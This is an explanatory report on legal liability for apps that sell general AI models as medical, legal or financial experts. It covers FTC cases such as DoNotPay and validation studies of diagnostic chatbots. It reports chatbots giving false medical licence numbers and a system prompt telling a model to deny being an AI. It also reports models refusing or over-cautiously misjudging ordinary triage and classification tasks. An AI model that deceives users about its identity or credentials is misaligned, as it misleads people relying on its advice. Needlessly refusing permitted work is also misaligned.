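# Liability for apps that sell general AI models as medical, legal or financial experts

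## How a general model becomes an advertised doctor, lawyer or adviser

A general model is an AI model built for many uses. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract, summarise accounts or describe a photograph. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and charge other businesses to use them, usually by the amount of text and images processed.

An app maker is a business that builds a product on someone else's general model and sells it under its own name. Many of these products write marketing copy or suggest recipes, where a mistake does little harm. Others serve high-stakes uses (medical, legal or financial), where an error can damage someone's health, rights or savings. Some app makers advertise such a product as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser without checking that it can do the work. Their claim is unvalidated, meaning that nobody has tested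 the app itself for the tasks and people described in the advertisement.

Several companies can stand between the model and the person who relies on the answer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one company upstream of another when it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the company that receives them is downstream. Starting from 36 model companies, they searched public documents and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. In that vocabulary a model company is upstream of an app maker, a cloud company that resells the model may sit between them, and the user is at the far downstream end. (EU law sorts the same companies into "providers" and "deployers", by tests of its own.)

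Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations produce one product together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) traces the difficulty to differences in what each organisation knows. Developers know their model's limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use it. The downstream firms that adapt the model to the settings where harm happens are often smaller and less technically capable.

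### An imagined mole app

A hypothetical small company sells a phone app for checking moles. It advertises results "as accurate as a dermatologist" and charges $9.99 a month. The user photographs a mole, and within seconds the app shows a verdict, "looks benign" or "see a doctor", with a few lines of explanation. The company has never compared those verdicts with dermatologists' diagnoses or with biopsies, and it states in its terms that the app gives no medical advice. It rents the model directly from a model company and sells the app through phone app stores in the United States and the European Union.

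Real listings come close to this. Baltanos Holding's listing for *DermaScan* advertises "Your AI Dermatologist" with "up to 98% accuracy" at spotting potential skin cancers, for $7.99 a week. Below that, a disclaimer states that the app provides no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. The listing cites no study for the accuracy figure, though one may exist, and does not present the app as running on a rented general model. The listing for *Derma AI* advertises "30+ AI Experts" for skin problems, including a "Pregnancy Skin Expert", but describes the app as a tool solely for licensed dermatology professionals.

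Apps that offered medical assessments were on sale before general AI models existed. Health Discovery Corporation began selling MelApp in 2011 for $1.99, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising. MelApp took a photograph of a mole and returned a low, medium or high risk of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The maker of such an app today can rent a general model that already accepts photographs, instead of needing software made for analysing moles.

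### From photograph to verdict

When a user of the mole app takes a picture, the app sends a request to the model company. The request contains the photograph, whatever the user typed, and the system prompt, a block of text that the user never sees. The model company's computers run the model on this input and return text, which the app displays under its own logo.

A developer can turn a general model into a "dermatologist" with a system prompt, which sets the persona, the scope and what to refuse. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined system prompts from 88 commercial AI products and describes them as the main way developers configure a general model into a specific product. One of these prompts contained the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

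The mole app would need only a few sentences of instructions, telling the model to act as an experienced dermatologist, study the photograph, judge whether the mole looks benign and keep a calm tone. Much the same code could present the model as a "tenancy lawyer" or "retirement planner" instead. In *API usage policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one app maker described a chat app in which OpenAI's model acts as "an expert longevity doctor", relying on the medical literature the model had absorbed in training.

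Unlike the mole app, some apps have a library of clinical guidelines, statutes or fund prospectuses. Software searches the library for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the request sent to the model. This can bring answers up to date and give them sources that users can check.

Telling a model that it is an expert adds no knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested twelve role instructions, eight of them expert roles. Every version of the expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, although expert roles improved results in five of eight categories of open-ended task. None of the roles was a doctor, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown. Still, app makers who use such an instruction to make answers sound like a specialist's may also make them slightly less reliable.

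*Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model company's baseline rules take priority over the app maker's system prompt, which in turn takes priority over the user's wishes. An answer can therefore reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom can see all the others' rules. *Position is Power* (2025) adds that users largely cannot see conflicts between these layers.

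The model produces the verdict on the mole, under instructions from two companies. The app maker writes the promise in the app's name, store listing and advertisement, none of which has to pass through the model. "As accurate as a dermatologist" would read the same if the app maker switched to a cheaper model. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), an audit of 6,233 medical chatbots, points out that names and descriptions shape users' trust before the first answer.

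### Who sees what

For the mole app, with its directly rented model, the parts divide up like this:

| Part of the product | Who makes it | Does the user see it? | Does the model company receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Model company | No | Yes, as its own product |
| System prompt | App maker | No | Yes, with each request |
| Photograph and question | User | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | The model, under instructions | Yes | Yes |
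| Name, advertisement, disclaimer | App maker | Yes | No, unless someone looks them up |

Model developers receive the requests that apps send but don't necessarily read them, and they keep records of them for a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policy (the contract rules on what customers may do with the model). Customers can keep most of their content out of those logs if OpenAI approves. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes its business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days but keeps them longer where it needs them to enforce its own policy.

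In other supply chains, the model company sees less. The mole app's maker could rent the model through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon does not share prompts or answers with model companies, though for some models Amazon keeps them for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model company sees neither the requests nor the advertisement. Some apps run their AI on the phone itself. The maker of *Skinmy*, a mole-scanning app that costs $14.99 a month, tells users that their photographs stay on the device unless they choose to upload them.

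Even the model company that sees the most about an app does not automatically see its advertisement. A system prompt about dermatology strongly suggests medical use, but it would look much the same whether the app maker was selling a rival to dermatologists or a revision aid for medical students. The advertisement is public, but someone has to look for it. The maker of the "longevity doctor" got a view from OpenAI's lawyers by writing to them and sending a link.

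The app maker also lacks some information. It knows its own prompt and advertisement, but it can learn how the model fails only from what the model company publishes or by testing the app. The mole app's maker has not tested its app.

### False claims and wrong answers

Complaints about AI doctors tend to combine issues that the law treats separately. One is a false claim about what the product can do. An advertisement that calls an app "as accurate as a dermatologist" is false if dermatologists do better on the moles that users photograph, even if no user has yet had a bad result. In 2015, for example, the FTC charged that the maker of MelApp had deceptively claimed that the app assessed melanoma risk accurately and that science had proven its accuracy.

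A chatbot that falsely claims to hold a licence misrepresents who is giving the advice, even if the advice is good. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's conversations with chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites. The reporter picked or created a doctor character, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. When prompted, every chatbot gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. These numbers appeared in the model's output, so a review of advertisements would not find them. Pennsylvania has sued another role-playing site, Character.AI, over the same kind of output.

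A wrong answer is an error in a particular case, such as telling a user that a melanoma "looks benign". An app with honest advertising can make this error, and so can a careful dermatologist. Wrong answers are also the source of physical harm, since a missed melanoma can spread. Nearly everyone with a melanoma that has not spread survives at least five years, compared with about 35% once it reaches distant organs. Some disputes start with a wrong answer and don't centre on an app maker or an advertisement. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, a CBS News report from July 2026, covered a suit over advice from the model company's own chatbot. The plaintiff's side accuses OpenAI of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice and of practising medicine without a licence, so a single complaint can mix the categories.

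The mole app's advertisement makes a claim about ability but does not claim a licence. However, the app's system prompt tells the model to play a dermatologist, and a user who asks "are you a real doctor?" might get a yes. Nobody has measured whether, or how often, the app gives wrong answers.

### Why an untested app may still work

An unvalidated model can still be accurate, and current general models are strong at medicine. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), four small, fast models scored between 92% and 99% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and between 74% and 85% when they had to name the diagnosis from a case. But a correct diagnosis is only part of a consultation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which also scores whether a model asks the essential questions and uses the required tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7%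 of cases but fully solved only 29.4%.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) did almost what an app maker does. They told three inexpensive general models to act as board-certified dermatologists and gave them photographs that patients had taken themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of the 78 cases, and the study scored each model and one of the dermatologists against the other two. On the strictest measure, the best model's first-choice diagnosis matched the pair's consensus 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the dermatologists. On the loosest, whether any suggested diagnosis appeared on either reference list, the model reached 68.4% and the dermatologists 74.4%. Each case cost about $0.0045, so one month's subscription to the mole app would pay for more than 2,000 checks.

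An app maker would be stretching the first pair of numbers to claim that its app is "as accurate as a dermatologist". The sample is small and leans towards hard cases, the answers were checked against other doctors' opinions rather than biopsies, and the photographs show rashes and infections as well as growths. The models' stated confidence also had little relation to how difficult the dermatologists had found a case, so an app could not safely use it to decide when to send someone to a doctor.

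The evidence on possible skin cancers is worse. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on close-up images of 100 skin lesions, 50 of them malignant. Each model missed about half of the malignant lesions, and all three called the same 20 of them benign. The researchers had to force the models to choose between benign and malignant, and stronger models have since appeared. Several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused the task. Such refusals are also a practical problem for the mole app's maker, who needs a model that will give a verdict.

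What the app maker builds around the model can make it perform better or worse. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians rated a specialised clinical tool above three leading general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models did better than two specialised tools. Scores for the model alone are therefore not enough to establish how well the mole app performs. Until someone tests the app on moles with known diagnoses, its maker can only guess, though the guess may be right.

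### One set of facts, several laws

The mole app can break several sets of rules at once because each applies to a different aspect of the same facts. Advertising law covers the accuracy claim and the missing proof. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it in the United States, and national consumer authorities do so in the EU. Licensing law forbids unauthorised practice, which means doing, or claiming to be qualified to do, work reserved for licensed professionals. State licensing boards and state lawyers enforce it in the United States. Product rules depend on the app's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. An app for spotting skin cancer may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates in the United States and national authorities regulate in the EU. The usage policy is a contract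 that the model company can enforce, most simply by cutting off access. A user whose melanoma the app missed can separately sue for compensation. A good defence to one claim may not answer another. Excellent test results would answer the charge of false advertising, but the company would still be selling a medical device without permission.

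## Advertising law and the proof an app maker must hold

An app maker can break US advertising law before anyone has used its app. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company commits one when it publishes a factual claim without evidence, even if the claim later proves true. The Act has no special rules for AI, so the FTC judges an advertisement for an AI lawyer by the same test it has used for other products, including mouthwash and television antennas.

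### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out the test in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress that drew on earlier rulings. A case starts with a message about the product, called a representation, or with a misleading omission. An accuracy percentage is an express representation. A name, a picture or two phrases placed side by side can imply one, and the FTC considers the advertisement as a whole.

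The FTC must then show that the message is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but not that anyone actually believed it. If reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. The FTC gives the example of people with a terminal illness, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. People worried about a lump or an eviction notice are arguably in a similar position.

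A company is not responsible for outlandish misreadings of its ads, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. An app maker might argue that "your pocket lawyer" is puffery. A seller of television antennas made that argument about the phrase "electronic miracle" in the 1970s and lost, because its other exaggerated claims made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior. A label like "AI dermatologist" is similarly hard to defend as puffery when it appears next to an accuracy figure.

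The message must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it concerns health, safety or how well a product works. Almost every advertisement for a medical, legal or financial app would fall into one of those categories.

Materiality also explains why the FTC does not have to prove injury. In the 1983 statement, injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept" because a buyer who would have chosen differently without the false claim has already been harmed. The FTC can therefore act without proof of further harm, such as a missed cancer or a lost lawsuit, as an outline of advertising law from the US advertisers' trade association also notes (ANA, 2025). The FTC does not have to prove intent either, since an honest mistake can mislead a buyer as badly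 as a lie. Evidence of intent still helps, because if a company meant to convey an implied claim, the FTC can presume that the claim was material and that consumers interpreted it reasonably.

### Proof before publication

The remaining requirement is substantiation, which means that an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. In a second policy statement, attached to a 1984 ruling, the FTC reasoned that every objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the advertiser had none. An advertiser without evidence therefore misleads consumers into thinking it has some, even if the claim is true. The duty also covers advertising agencies, so an app maker's marketing firm needs to ask what evidence supports the claim.

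A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the proof it advertises. For other claims, the FTC decides how much proof is needed by weighing the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. A few good answers in a demonstration are unlikely to be enough for a high-stakes use, where the consequences of error are serious.

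The FTC can charge an app maker with making false claims and with making unsubstantiated ones. To prove that a claim is false, it needs evidence of how the app performs, which can come from any date. A claim is unsubstantiated if the app maker lacked adequate evidence for it when the advertisement ran, so the FTC only has to establish what evidence the app maker had then. If the app maker tested nothing, the FTC can bring this second charge without testing the app.

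Supporting evidence that a company obtains after making a claim does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue, whether gaps in the earlier evidence matter, and how broad an order should be. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the agency considers a complaint "often inappropriate". It will not wait while a company runs the tests it should have run before making the claim.

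### Why a disclaimer seldom helps

Disclaimers like the mole app's rarely protect an app maker that makes a bold claim. According to the FTC, accurate information further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may fail for the same reason. A seller may also have broken the law if a deceptive claim led to the first contact with a buyer, even if the buyer later learns the truth. For an app, the first contact is usually an advertisement or a store listing, and users see the terms later, if at all.

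Such a disclaimer also tends to leave the accuracy claim intact, since someone can read both "98% accurate" and "not medical advice" and still believe the 98%. A useful qualification would limit the claim, for example by stating next to the figure that the company had tested the app only on rashes. The FTC generally accepts qualifications that are clear and conspicuous, but the company would still need evidence for the narrower claim.

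### The mole app and its predecessors

"As accurate as a dermatologist" is an express claim about health, so the FTC could presume that it matters to buyers. The mole app's maker has no evidence for the claim, and its disclaimer is in the terms. The FTC could bring a case without showing that the app had missed a melanoma, or even that it was less accurate than a dermatologist.

In 2015 the FTC brought a very similar case against MelApp's maker and another against the marketers of Mole Detective, a rival app. In both, it alleged that the defendants lacked adequate evidence for their claims. MelApp's maker and Mole Detective's developer agreed not to claim that an app detects melanoma unless human clinical testing of that app supports the claim. One marketer of Mole Detective settled only some months later. Jessica Rich, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said then that the agency had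 found no scientific evidence that the app could assess melanoma risk accurately.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

The FTC's best-known case against an AI professional concerns DoNotPay, a subscription service that began as a way to contest traffic tickets. The company charged $36 every two months, or $49.99 a month for a small-business plan. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", promised "ironclad" demand letters and offered to help users sue for assault without hiring a lawyer. Its website attributed a quotation comparing the robot lawyer favourably with human ones to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young writers.

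The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* describes a much more limited product. A user who wanted to sue for assault supplied a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant stock reply to anything the user typed. It produced a half-page letter containing the user's phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the FTC alleged that it performed no such check.

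DoNotPay's app relied partly on another company's general model, through a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and also used chatbot software and a language-processing model. According to the FTC, none of these had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced, and the company had not hired lawyers to test them. Users complained that the service failed to ask for relevant facts and produced documents they could not use.

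DoNotPay had also received warnings. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened an investigation in November 2021. Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the company kept using the phrase. In June 2023, after a cease-and-desist notice from the Bar, the company said it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC found it still in use months later.

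The FTC broke DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claim down into specific abilities. It alleged that the company had said its service applied the relevant law to each user's facts, used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines, and detected violations on business websites. The FTC charged that these claims were "false, misleading or unsubstantiated", so it did not have to choose between proving that the product was bad and proving that the company had no evidence. A second count alleged outright falsehoods, including claims about legal features that the basic membership did not contain.

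DoNotPay settled with the FTC in September 2024, and the commission approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The email had to explain that the FTC believed DoNotPay lacked sufficient proof that it worked like a human lawyer.

For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that an online service performs like a professional unless the company holds competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The ban covers professional services beyond law, including accounting and medical, pharmaceutical and psychological services, so the company would need the same kind of evidence to claim that a service performs like a doctor. Qualified people must produce the evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. DoNotPay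 must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its claims.

The order places few restrictions on the product. DoNotPay may keep selling legal documents of any quality if it describes them honestly. According to the FTC's reply to one member of the public, that person wanted it to require clear disclaimers about possible errors and a detailed explanation of how the AI operates, but the final order includes neither requirement.

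### Ferguson's narrower reading

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, voted for the case but wrote separately to limit its meaning. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as every other industry. It said Congress had given the agency power over deception but no power to "regulate AI standing alone".

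Ferguson also refused to endorse the California Bar's position that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. The FTC does not enforce licensing laws. Ferguson doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised something less. Two days later, in a speech titled *Staying in Our Lane*, Ferguson (2024) urged consumer protection agencies to resist using their broad laws to solve other problems.

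On this view, an app maker can satisfy the FTC either by testing the app until it has support for the claim or by making a more modest claim. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair at the time, held a similar view. She joined the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, in which Holyoak (2024) expressed hope that AI would make services cheaper and denied that the settlement told consumers to use expensive professionals. The commissioners disagreed about how far the FTC should go in policing AI, but they all considered an untested claim to match a lawyer an easy case.

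### Workado and Cox Media Group

The FTC continued to bring these cases after the change of administration in January 2025. In April 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, it announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind it correctly classified AI-written text from outside academia only about 53% of the time.

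Like many app makers, Workado used a model it had not built, trained or adjusted. According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway made the model for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text and then released it publicly. Workado put its own name on the detector and sold it to people checking other kinds of writing, such as marketing copy. It had not tested whether the detector performed as advertised, according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. Even if the model worked well on scholarly abstracts, that was not evidence for the claim Workado made.

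Unlike the order against DoNotPay, the order against Workado requires the company to post a description of its supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making an accuracy claim. Customers and rivals can then look for weaknesses in that evidence without waiting for the FTC.

Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold local businesses an AI-powered service called "Active Listening", which supposedly listened to conversations near smart devices and aimed advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The companies also told customers that the people targeted had opted in, because users accept terms of service when they install apps. The FTC replied that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to something so invasive. Although that point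 concerns consent, it fits the agency's general reluctance to accept unread terms as a defense.

The FTC (2026) finalized the orders on August 27, requiring payments totalling $930,000. Rijo reported in *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) that the companies had eight days to pay. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the means to deceive its customers, a theory it had earlier used against the AI writing tool Rytr.

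The two cases show that the FTC still applied the test after the change of administration. They are weaker evidence that the current FTC will pursue apps sold as AI doctors, lawyers or financial advisers, since neither product was for a high-stakes use. Cox's main problem was selling an entirely different product from the one it advertised, rather than overstating how well an AI model worked.

A July 2026 proposal would take the FTC in a different direction by treating AI developers as likely deceptive if they "steer" their models' answers towards objectives users don't expect and don't disclose it. The theory is that companies market AI as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer, and that the US Constitution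 protects such editorial choices. Fentonmiller was the FTC's contact attorney in the DoNotPay case and supports the actions against DoNotPay and Workado. The proposal is also in tension with Ferguson's earlier insistence that the FTC is not an AI regulator. Even without the proposal, a specific accuracy claim like Workado's can be challenged under the existing test.

### Small payments and few cases

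The amounts that companies have paid are modest:

| Case | Claim that the FTC challenged | Payment | Commission vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp (2015) | Assesses melanoma risk accurately | $17,963 | 4–1 |
| Mole Detective (2015) | Detects melanoma, even early | $3,930 from the developer; about $58,000 from a later marketer | 4–1 to sue |
| DoNotPay (2025) | Works like a human lawyer | $193,000 | 5–0 |
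| Workado (2025) | Detects AI text with 98% accuracy | None | 3–0 |
| Cox and two suppliers (2026) | Targets advertisements using overheard speech | $930,000 in total | 2–0 |

Some of these sums are small because the businesses were small. US sales of Mole Detective in 2012 and 2013 were just over $50,000, according to Mondaq's *Marketer to Pay $58K to FTC for Allegedly Deceptive Mobile Apps* (2015), so the later marketer's payment may have taken most or all of the proceeds. DoNotPay's $193,000 equals about 900 annual subscriptions at the price in the complaint. According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company's spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers" out of millions. If the company had millions of paying customers, the payment was a minor expense.

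The FTC also has limited power to take money for a first offence. Until 2021, it often asked federal courts to order refunds in the same lawsuit that stopped the deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that the provision behind those requests allows a court to halt a practice but not to order repayment. To get refunds for ordinary deception, the FTC must now win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An app maker that invented test results would probably meet that standard, but one that sincerely believed in an untested model might not, which gives it less reason to offer a large settlement.

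A company generally faces a fine only for a second offence. Breaking a final order carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. The order is therefore a greater threat than the initial payment, particularly to a company that expects to keep advertising for the next 20 years, though the owner of a cheap app may prefer to shut the app down.

The FTC can recover more when a company also breaks a more specific law. Federal law on online subscriptions, for example, allows refunds and penalties for a first offence, so an app maker could pay more for making a subscription hard to cancel than for offering untested diagnoses. In October 2026, the FTC began sending over $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, after charging the company with deceiving customers about cash advances and making subscriptions hard to cancel.

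DoNotPay and Workado both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on how the deception test applies to a product built on someone else's model. DoNotPay's order treats the alleged facts as true only if the FTC later sues to collect the money DoNotPay owes, so a customer who sues still has to prove them.

Enforcement is also rare compared with the number of products. The audit by Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood covered 6,233 medical chatbots, but the table lists only two medical cases, both more than a decade old. The table may understate the FTC's activity, because the FTC requests advertisers' evidence privately and seldom announces an investigation before it ends. Some app makers may quietly change their claims after receiving a letter. Still, an app maker deciding whether to pay for testing would be right to think a public case unlikely.

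### State laws and private suits

Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many resemble the FTC Act. State attorneys general enforce these laws and can often seek penalties for a first violation, an advantage over the FTC. In 2024, for example, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for its hospital AI. A state can act when the FTC has other priorities, though most states must also choose among many possible targets.

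Most states let consumers sue as well. One DoNotPay user sued in California, complaining that the company was "not actually a robot, a lawyer, nor a law firm". The user had ordered several legal documents and found some too poorly drafted to use. According to the ABA Journal, DoNotPay agreed to settle in June 2024, three months before the FTC announced its case. A law firm that sued DoNotPay had less success, because the judge found the firm had suffered no harm.

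As that dismissal illustrates, private plaintiffs usually have to show a loss of their own, while the FTC does not. A disappointed user may be able to point only to the subscription price, which was $216 a year at DoNotPay, so such claims are seldom worth a lawyer's time unless many customers sue together.

In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove that an advertisement is false or misleading. Public officials in California can demand the advertiser's evidence, but private plaintiffs cannot win merely by pointing out that there is none. Someone suing there over an untested app might therefore have to pay to test it.

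## What it takes to validate a claim

A plaintiff, regulator or app maker who pays for testing has to decide what to test. The cheapest option is to rely on the model's existing benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Current general models do very well on medical benchmarks, but the scores measure performance under the benchmark's conditions, and an app changes most of those conditions.

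### How an app differs from its model

The app maker adds instructions to a general model, and sometimes a document library that may be out of date or return the wrong passage. More elaborate systems can help, but not always by much. One evaluation cited in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* found that elaborate clinical systems were modestly more accurate than the plain models but processed more than ten times as much text.

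The score may also come from a different model than the one the app runs on. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested the cheaper, faster models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI instead of their flagships, because developers of symptom checkers are most likely to choose those. If an app maker uses one of these smaller models but quotes the flagship's exam results, those results do not validate the product it sells.

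Benchmark questions are also unusually complete. An exam writer knows which details matter and includes the patient's age, history and stiff neck. A person with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is relevant.

Finally, the model can change after the test. The model company may retire a version, or the app maker may switch to a cheaper one. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models the same 45 descriptions of symptoms, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and later releases up to GPT-5.2 brought no overall improvement.

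The kinds of error did change between versions. All of GPT-3.5's mistakes were overcautious, compared with 69% of one later model's and 99% of those made by a version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the only model that failed to recognise an emergency, in 5 of 40 attempts. The set contained only two emergencies, so this is weak evidence about GPT-5. Still, an app maker that had tested an older model and then upgraded to GPT-5 would have had no warning of these failures. Individual models were also inconsistent. When asked repeatedly, one gave both right and wrong advice on 44% of the cases. Testing each question only once can miss this.

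### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how much accuracy drops when ordinary people use a model. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, then stated what they would do and which conditions they had considered.

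Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

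The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when tested alone. Some of this loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of what was necessary. More was lost after the models answered, because they suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones.

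Wording mattered as well. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other, who wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, to go to an emergency room.

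Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

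The study's participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 each for acting out a script, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more fully, or less coherently. The scoring gave no credit to someone who called an ambulance when the doctors had chosen a trip to the emergency department. The models date from 2024, and participants used them through a plain chat window. Bean and colleagues call their result a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that higher exam scores will necessarily help real users.

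### Trials published in 2026

Some of the loss seems fixable. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a symptom checker that Google built on its Gemini model and offered through the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of the model's instructions. One version told the model only to stick to health topics and left the user to lead the conversation. The other four made the model interview the user and were on average 27.6% more accurate.

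In a blind comparison on 517 conversations, the app's list of five possible diagnoses was also more likely to include the correct one than lists by clinicians who had read the same conversation. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, which is much of what a doctor does. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched what the user reported hearing from a healthcare provider, and only 1,228 users reported one. The comparison also scored the app's answers, not what users understood or did next, which is the stage at which the Oxford participants lost much of their accuracy.

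A second Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 802 US adults talked to a chatbot before a medical appointment. A version with a structured workflow took account of the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same model with minimal instructions.

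Both trials support the Oxford finding that a model in a bare chat window underperforms. Neither included a group using web search, so they don't overturn the finding that chatbot users did no better than people without a chatbot. They do show that instructions can make a large difference to how the same model performs.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test, as well as the model's ability, affects how often consumer health AI appears to misjudge the urgency of a case. If so, app makers should test under the conditions of ordinary use, with free text if users type freely or phone photographs if they send those.

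### What "as accurate as a dermatologist" would require

Researchers at Northwestern and Memorial Sloan Kettering have done part of the validation needed for ten consumer skin cancer apps, using photographs of 193 patients with one biopsied lesion each. Seugling (2026) summarises their study in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*. The apps' sensitivity, the share of malignant and premalignant lesions they flagged, ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%. Their specificity, the share of other lesions they cleared, ranged from 0% to 80%.

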